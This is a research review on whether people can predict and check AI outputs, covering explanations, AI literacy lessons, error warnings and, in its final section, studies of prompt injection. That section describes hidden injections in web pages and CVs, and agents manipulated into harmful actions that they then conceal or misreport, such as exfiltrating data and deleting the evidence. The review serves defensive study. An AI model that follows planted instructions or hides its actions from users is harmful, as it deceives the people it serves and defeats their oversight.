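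Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

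People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results compared with showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. For example, if people who see explanations accept five right answers they would otherwise have rejected and five wrong answers they would otherwise have corrected, their score stays the same.

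Highlighting may have encouraged people to stop reading early. In a pilot with beer reviews, someone could read a highlighted positive sentence at the start and miss a negative ending. Highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced over-reliance somewhat but did not make people more accurate overall. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over other explanations.

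Explanations could still have taught people something about the AI, because the study measured how accurate their decisions were, not how well they could predict its outputs. But if explanations had helped them anticipate its errors, they should have accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which users can read without training. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well they enable a person to infer what the model will answer to related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say that penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation helped the reader predict the model's answer, even though not all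 birds can fly.

An explanation can be factually correct and still lead users to predict the model's next answer wrongly. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect pork belly to be hard to find there too, but when researchers asked, GPT-4 answered that it was not. A user who checked the explanation's facts would have found no error and still made the wrong prediction.

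Chen and colleagues measured two properties of explanations, precision and generality. Precision is how often the model's answer to a follow-up question matches the one a reader infers from the explanation, counting only questions for which the reader can infer an answer. If a reader can infer answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 83%. Generality is how varied those six questions are, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity. For instance, an explanation about people in general applies to more varied questions than one about Muslims and pork.

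On yes/no questions that required several facts, people predicted the models' answers with a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or justified the answer afterwards made no clear difference. Language models wrote the follow-up questions specifically to test the explanations, but people could infer an answer to only about 59% of them.

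The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it does not show how many of these answers people would have predicted anyway. The content of the explanations did affect predictions. In a separate check, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also could not recognise the more useful explanations by reading them. Chen and colleagues had people rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with precision. Different people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of 0.388, so disagreement between raters does not explain the near-zero correlation with precision. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

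### Large gains in confidence and small gains in accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to yes/no questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after seeing its explanation as well. Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups, made in different ways, such as adding a relevant fact, replacing a key word with a similar one or asking a language model to write a new question.

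Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same question twice, since the explanation always came second. Even so, a user who becomes this much more confident sees less reason to check the model's next answer, but is almost as likely to predict it incorrectly.

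People's accuracy rose by six points on follow-ups with an added fact, stayed the same on those written by Llama-3.3, and fell by two points on those written by GPT-3.5. The study's abstract therefore overstates the human result when it calls the improvement consistent for both people and language models. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

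The participants' written reasons show that people did best when the explanation contained a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. They were uncertain when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. An irrelevant but persuasive detail could lead them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous.

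Good writing can also make wrong answers harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The study suggests that users may struggle to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely fluent, though it did not test whether they could predict a model's next answer.

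### When another model makes the predictions

Much of the recent work replaces the human predictor with a language model, which makes it practical to test thousands of cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, examined the explanations of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, two patients' records differed in one or two details. The predictor saw the examined model's answer for one patient and predicted whether that model would diagnose heart disease in the other.

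*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three smaller models produced the explanations, and GPT-5-mini was the main predictor. The table compares the results with those of Hong and Roth's earlier study, in which language models also made predictions. Ranges cover different models or types of explanation.

| Test | Predictor | Type of explanation | Gain in accuracy, in points |
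|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, yes/no questions | 28 people | Both types | 2 |
| The same study | Weaker language model | Both types | 30–32 |
| The same study | Stronger language model | Both types | 15–16 |
| Mayne and colleagues, pairs of cases | Five language models | The model's own explanation | 4–11 |
| Hong and Roth, Wikipedia passages | GPT-5-mini | Reasoning before the answer | 18–24 |
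| The same study | GPT-5-mini | Justification after the answer | 3–4 |

The gains for language models are much larger than the gain for people in the yes/no study, but the two are not directly comparable because the models could judge the available information insufficient, whereas people had to guess. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing. Part of its gain may therefore have come from attempting more questions.

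Language models may also be poor substitutes for human predictors. In the yes/no study, their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied. The results with language models show that explanations contain usable information, but not that human readers would use it.

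Much of that information is about the task and would be just as useful for predicting a different model. For example, if the reasoning shows that a passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, a predictor can infer that any competent model will decline to say when that office opened. In the Wikipedia study, a Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

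Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. They used a measure called normalised simulatability gain,

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of errors, depending on the model family, and other models' explanations removed 28% to 33%. The difference was consistent, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that outsiders lack. But it was also small, and roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from another model's explanation.

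Some errors were unavoidable, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on a single run do not account for this. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could have removed only 77.8% of the errors. The model's explanations removed 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the errors that remained.

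Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The pedestrians' sex seems to have influenced the choice, but a user who believed the explanation would have had no reason to suspect it.

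### Finding flaws that the user does not suspect

The researchers found that inconsistency by comparing two versions of the same case. A user with only one version would have to work out from the explanation that something was wrong. This is hardest when a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. For example, a model trained on chest X-rays might learn to recognise the label of a hospital with many seriously ill patients instead of signs of disease.

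Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in training data and produced models that demonstrably relied on them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they tested three types of explanation: scores for the importance of each part of the input, measures of the influence of broader concepts, and rankings of training examples by their relevance to an output. All three were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The importance scores also sometimes highlighted a spurious cue in models that did not rely on it.

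*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown cues. However, researchers can compare a model that relies on a planted cue with one that does not, whereas an ordinary user has only one model and cannot tell which features of its explanations are unusual.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to prompts, most of them from real users, and used a second model to investigate the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function that generated random numbers, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the second model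 renamed them "a" and "b". The original names did not match what the function did, and Gemma had relied on them instead of doing the arithmetic.

They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations help predict the effect of such edits. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and the result was similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers deliberately trained the flaws into the model.

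The tools did influence the language models that made the predictions, but helpful and misleading evidence cancelled out. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the feature caused the behaviour. Untrained users seem unlikely to get more from the same output.

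The edits themselves were more informative. A user who suspects that a detail is influencing an answer can change that detail and ask again. This tests the suspicion without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. However, Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version, and a user who compares only one response to each could mistake random variation for an effect. The user also has to think of the right detail to change.

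Adversarial inputs pose a similar difficulty because the user does not know which part of the material caused the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a supplier's report with a hidden instruction, highlighting the text that most influenced the summary could in principle expose the instruction. Asking the assistant why it mentioned no faults might be less useful, because it could give a plausible reason that left out the instruction.

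The experiments with human predictors do not show whether explanations would help people notice such an attack, because participants predicted answers or judged advice on questions and reviews that no attacker had designed. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations only where models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether their results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasons.

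## What general lessons and warnings about AI errors achieve

Behaviour descriptions and explanations are about a particular model or answer. Schools and employers more often teach people about AI in general, for instance that a language model predicts likely words, that its output can include invented facts, and that users should check it. Researchers use the term "AI literacy" for the knowledge and skills this teaching is meant to give.

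A general lesson is easy to give and doesn't need rewriting for every new version of a model, but it leaves users to work out which answers are wrong. A simple measure of how well they do this is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. This acceptance gap shrinks when users accept more wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject more right ones (under-reliance). It is zero for people who accept answers at random, whether they accept most answers or only a few.

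### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on pupils in their last year at Estonian secondary schools. They invited 72 schools, ten of which took part, and randomly assigned the pupils to read either the lesson or a control text. Both texts began with a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, which was all the control text contained. The lesson also covered how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts and what kinds of mistakes it makes, with screenshots of real examples and warnings that it can fail at simple logic problems and present wrong answers with great confidence. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

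The pupils then worked on eight mathematics competition puzzles meant for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. The researchers had picked four right answers and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. Pupils could adopt GPT-4o's answer or reject it and choose from four others. In one of the wrong solutions, an object weighed minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils adopted the answer.

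Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was 48.7% among the 19 pupils who had read the lesson and 55.9% among the 17 who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pupils rejected 36.8% of the correct answers with the lesson and 19.1% without it, a significant difference. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was therefore 14.5 percentage points with the lesson and 25 points without it.

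At these rates, if the assistant in the earlier example gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, pupils who had read the lesson would accept one or two fewer wrong answers than the others but reject 14 more right ones. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle in only 22 of those cases.

The sample was too small to show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who read the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which removed hasty readers from the lesson group but not the control group. They mention an earlier five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students, so short lessons may sometimes work.

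One possible explanation for the result is that learning about ChatGPT's mistakes put pupils off all its answers. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by seven points, a change too small for the study to detect reliably.

The time pupils took also suggests that careful thought was not enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers adopted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But pupils who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them. The lesson did not make pupils slower.

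Pupils also could not follow some of the lesson's advice, such as asking ChatGPT the same question several times or requesting its reasoning step by step, because they had only a screenshot during the test.

### Two hours with practice

A longer lesson produced more encouraging results among pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, but much of it was practice. Pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups on tasks that each came with a goal and a first prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

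Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to help them work on six science problems unlike the workshop tasks. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. The researchers did not tell the pupils that three of the six prompts left out important information and were likely to produce incomplete answers.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
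| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers. Both groups were more likely to consider an answer correct if it came from a good prompt, but this difference was significantly larger among the workshop pupils. This measure is indirect, because Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations and so could not compare each pupil's verdict with the answer itself. They had checked separately that the poor prompts led to low-quality answers and the good prompts to high-quality ones.

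The evidence that the workshop helped pupils recognise poor prompts is weaker. Clerc and colleagues measured this with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of good prompts accepted) − z(share of poor prompts accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that someone accepts good and poor prompts equally often. The average was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, which was not a significant difference.

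Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act when they noticed a problem. The follow-up questions support this, as do pupils' scores when they replaced a good prompt with their own. Pupils who had not attended the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced the prompt than when they kept it, but workshop pupils did not lose marks.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, not individual pupils at random, so one group may have been better at science from the start. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of their ability in science. The analysis also did not allow for similarities between pupils in the same class. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and leaving them out may have made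 the workshop group look more diligent. The comparison group had no alternative lesson, so the extra attention the workshop group received from the researchers could also have affected the results.

### Why the two lessons had different results

The workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as the average pupil spent on the Estonian text, and it let pupils practise judging real answers. The practice may matter more than the length, since in Rismani and colleagues' study of a writing assistant, a longer video explaining how the assistant worked did not reduce the number of flawed suggestions people accepted.

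The two tests also required different skills. The Estonian pupils had to find a mistake in a finished solution to have good reason to reject it, which could mean solving much of the puzzle themselves. The French pupils could tell that the suggested prompt lacked a detail by comparing it with the exercise sheet, without knowing the answer to the science problem. They could also ask another question if they were unsure about the chatbot's answer.

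The studies therefore cannot show whether the length of the lesson, the practice or the type of test made the difference. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign pupils to the same lesson with or without practice, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers. A test two days later would still not show whether the habits lasted.

### Telling people to be careful

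*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a warning much shorter than either lesson, an instruction to remain sceptical. In four experiments, a total of 131 people sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They did this first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI.

All 131 participants learned that the AI was good at the task but sometimes made errors. The researchers encouraged 70 of them to use its advice. They told the other 61 that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

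The instruction made almost no difference to how often people accepted right or wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau also measured how well participants told the two kinds of image apart, using d′. Right advice raised d′ by 1.5 in the group without the instruction and by 1.4 in the sceptical group, a small but credible difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively, too close to tell apart. At most, the instruction slightly reduced over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

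Participants' trust changed more than their behaviour. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose after the AI became less accurate, but according to its results and discussion sections, trust fell. Peters also reports a fall in an account published by the research centre TRR 318. When the AI became accurate again, participants performed as well as at the beginning, but their trust did not recover.

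*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reported some better results with an easier task. Participants imagined that they were doctors and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about all ten that had one mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells. In earlier studies using this kind of task, people working alone misclassified at most 6% of samples.

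The first experiment compared ways of describing the AI's accuracy to 175 students. Those told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed the wrong advice in 13% of cases, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those told nothing about its accuracy.

Vicente and Matute conclude that people should be told an AI's error rate as well as its accuracy, but the two descriptions did not differ significantly in their effects. Only the group told "20% wrong" differed significantly from the group given no information, and only for the last five of the ten wrong recommendations. The experiment supports giving people some information about errors more than it supports one wording over the other.

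The students who had received no information were also the best at estimating how often the AI had been wrong. Their average estimate was 22%, compared with a true rate of 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough for them to identify which recommendations to reject.

In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes significantly reduced errors. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with another 165 people, the warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice. The table compares how the warnings and the Estonian lesson affected acceptance rates, which were calculated from the published results.

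| Intervention | Right advice accepted, with / without intervention | Wrong advice accepted, with / without intervention | Change in acceptance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, written lesson | 63% / 81% | 49% / 56% | −11 |
| Peters and Scharlau, instruction to be sceptical | 85% / 86% | 44% / 46% | +1 |
| Vicente and Matute, "20% wrong" | 98% / 99% | 13% / 29% | +15 |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning | About 99% / 99% | 17% / 30% | +12 |
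| The same warning, repeated experiment | 99% / 99% | 32% / 35% | +3 |

The medical warnings did not make people reject correct advice, probably because anyone who doubted it could look at the cells again and see the correct answer. Pupils in Estonia had to work through a puzzle to check the advice they doubted.

The repeated experiment also included 78 people who worked without the AI. They made mistakes on 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 32% for people who had its advice and a warning. The warning therefore did not prevent most of the harm from the wrong advice, even though people could do the task well alone.

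All the participants then classified more samples without advice. On the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong, the error rate was 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped prevent people from carrying the AI's bias into their own decisions. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

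All these warnings came before the task. In another study, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance. Peters and Scharlau cite that study and suggest that a constant disclaimer may work better than a single message at the start.

### Learning which questions not to ask

A lesson can also influence what people ask an AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested this with 592 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. They randomly assigned participants to watch a 3-minute-40-second animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, view seven images with the same content, or view an infographic about healthy eating.

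Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). The lower-risk questions were about general knowledge, such as what gout is. The higher-risk questions usually need a clinician's judgement, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| Average result | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating infographic |
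|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions, 1–5 | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions, 1–5 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT, 0–5 | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, 1–5 | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT the higher-risk questions but did not change their willingness to ask the lower-risk ones, even though their trust in ChatGPT fell. The effect may have been selective because the lessons covered the kinds of question to avoid, and the images included examples of questions to ask and not to ask.

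The trial measured intentions straight after the lesson, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that these intentions may not lead to changes in behaviour. Participants did not ask ChatGPT any of the questions or judge its answers. Someone who follows the advice will ask fewer risky questions but may be no better at noticing a wrong answer to a simple question.

The advice could also become outdated. Ayre and colleagues based it on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and they note that ChatGPT has since gained the ability to search for sources.

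### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who know more about AI might become too sure that they can use it well. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland. About 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, and half of the people used ChatGPT. They could earn extra money by accurately judging how well they had done.

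ChatGPT improved people's results, but users overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and they often copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer without checking.

This correlation does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, because the researchers compared people with different levels of AI literacy and did not teach anyone. Someone who tends to overrate their abilities may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test results. Overestimating a score is also different from accepting a wrong answer, although a person who feels sure of a result has less reason to check it.

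The Estonian trial tests the effect of teaching more directly, though it was small. Pupils who read the lesson said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly from that of pupils who read the control text. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence averaged 3.58 after the lesson and 3.67 after the control text.

Other studies have found different relationships between knowledge and reliance. Puppart and Aru cite research which found that clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely than those who were extremely familiar with it to choose treatments that matched an AI's recommendations. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and knowledge of it had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. An employer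 who needs people to check an AI's work should not choose them by how much they say they know about AI.

### What makes people more selective

The interventions with the most selective effects either taught people to tell good cases from bad ones or used a task where they already could. Workshop pupils had practised checking whether a prompt and its answer suited the task. The Australian participants had learned which kinds of health question to avoid. People classifying tissue samples could see the correct answer for themselves. In the puzzle and image experiments, people learned that the AI made mistakes but had no easy way to identify them. The Estonian pupils rejected more right answers, and telling people to be sceptical hardly changed what they accepted.

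The hotel review results in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, because participants knew where the AI was weak but often could not supply the right answer themselves. However, the pattern comes from a few studies with different tasks and outcomes, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Being able to check an answer is also not enough. In the repeated medical experiment, people who had read the warning that the AI could make mistakes could have classified almost every sample correctly by looking at the cells. But with the AI's advice on the screen, they still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong.

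## Whether users notice manipulated inputs

In the tissue-sample experiments, participants could see the cells that proved the AI wrong. Users of a manipulated model usually have less evidence of a problem, because an attacker can hide the planted text and the model's answer may look normal even after the model has followed that text.

### How much of an attack a user can see

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how many prompt injections on the public web are visible to people. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 public web archive, and two indexes of internet servers, for phrases typical of these attacks. They found 15,387 injections after excluding pages that only discussed such attacks, then used an automated browser to check which ones a visitor would see.

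| Where the injection was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In data that browsers do not display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In the page itself, but concealed | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| In the page itself and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone or unreachable when the researchers checked | 1,669 | 10.8% |

Even among the injections still present in the page itself, only 8% were visible. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below a common readability standard, and some visitors could still read such text. The researchers also searched for known phrases, so they would miss a visible instruction worded like ordinary content.

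Many of these injections were not aimed at users. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, which is closer to the earlier example of a supplier's report with a hidden line.

When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, only 81 of 5,200 responses (1.6%) followed the planted instruction. In about 16% of responses, the model pointed out the injection, so users may learn from the answer about text they could not see themselves. These warnings are an unreliable safeguard, since in six cases a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

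Job applicants have also hidden instructions in their CVs. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, reproduce 13 examples from CVs on the site. Most tell an AI system to describe the applicant as an excellent candidate. In every case they identified, the applicant had hidden the text from human recruiters by setting it in very small white type.

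The agent's answer may not reveal the attack either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of this. For example, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker tried to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted five stars.

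Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of runs. In about 53% of those harmful runs, its final answer also met the requirements for concealment, so the overall success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action much less often, and its final answer met the requirements in about 24% of its harmful runs. Someone who read only the final answer would therefore have had no clear sign of the attack in roughly a quarter to a half of the harmful runs, depending on the model.

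A language model judged the answers, so these percentages don't estimate how many people would be fooled. Its standard was strict, and it counted an answer as a failure for even a subtle hint of the attack, which many users might have missed. However, the attackers were trying to conceal their attacks and could see the whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually cannot.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

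To test whether people notice such attacks, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory (HAT-Lab), a platform that exposes people to a compromised agent. They recruited 303 people through Prolific. About half used AI every day, 89% had a university degree, and 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs.

Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent's help. Something went wrong in every task, but the researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate, so that participants would not be on their guard.

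| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" in the German way |
| Choose the best job applicant | Overrated one applicant |
| Write a medical report | Reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a programmer's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question with sources | Stopped searching the web and invented its citations |
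| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious one |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Put private health details into the flight booking |
| Reply to emails | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Added $10 to one company's fare |

The agents ran on GPT-4o. The manipulations worked in 98.9% of the researchers' trial runs, so nearly every participant would have encountered them.

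Li and colleagues also compared three warnings. Some participants got a one-time notice at the start. Others got a persistent reminder, a small icon and message beside each of the agent's responses. The rest got an interrupting alert, a dialog box that appeared when the output was suspicious and had to be acknowledged before they could continue. Every group got a warning, but only 24% of participants confirmed having seen the one-time notice, so most of that group worked as if there had been none.

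In a questionnaire for each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as detection. They also asked what had seemed wrong, and counted an attack as correctly identified if the participant's description matched it.

### What people noticed

The table shows the detection rates, with the number of tasks worked out from the published percentages.

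| Warning | All participants | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

People correctly identified the problem in 2.7% of tasks with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert, a dialog box that stopped them at the suspicious output. Even with the alert, they reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

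The 8.6% is a share of tasks, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of participants. Each person did three tasks and so had three chances to notice something. Across all groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack.

The paper also reports group sizes inconsistently. According to the text, the researchers randomly assigned 101 people to the notice, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. Only the table figures fit the published overall detection rate of 14.1%, since nearly equal groups would have produced about 18%. The comparison depends on random assignment, so if the researchers recruited some groups at different times or in different ways, the warnings may not account for the whole difference between the groups.

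If the groups were comparable, the alert clearly did better than the one-time notice. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 23 if we treat every task as independent. The real interval is wider, because people who noticed one attack may have been more likely to notice another. The alert's advantage over the reminder is much less certain, at only 5 points with an interval from about −4 to 14.

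Participants' comments suggest several reasons why they missed the attacks. Some concentrated on finishing the task and paid no attention to security. One trusted the agent after checking that the first few results were correct. Another trusted the AI's logic and looked only for small syntax errors. These checks might catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can tamper with a single result and leave the rest correct.

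HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed the attacks when asked in a questionnaire, which is easier than spotting them unprompted. It didn't measure how many attacks people stopped. In the email task, for example, someone might realise that the agent had behaved strangely only after it had sent the personal information.

### Why alerts helped most when checking was easy

The benefit of the alert varied greatly between tasks.

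| Task | Detection with one-time notice | Detection with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Emails | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how much work it took to check the output. Someone interrupted while reviewing a cover letter could read it again and find the odd spelling. Users can also check an invented citation fairly quickly by looking for the source. But the transport comparison contained no visible mistake, and participants would have needed the other company's real fare to discover the extra $10. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply.

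People who get an alert know when to check but may not be able to. In the experiments on AI errors, warnings were also most useful when people could easily see the right answer themselves.

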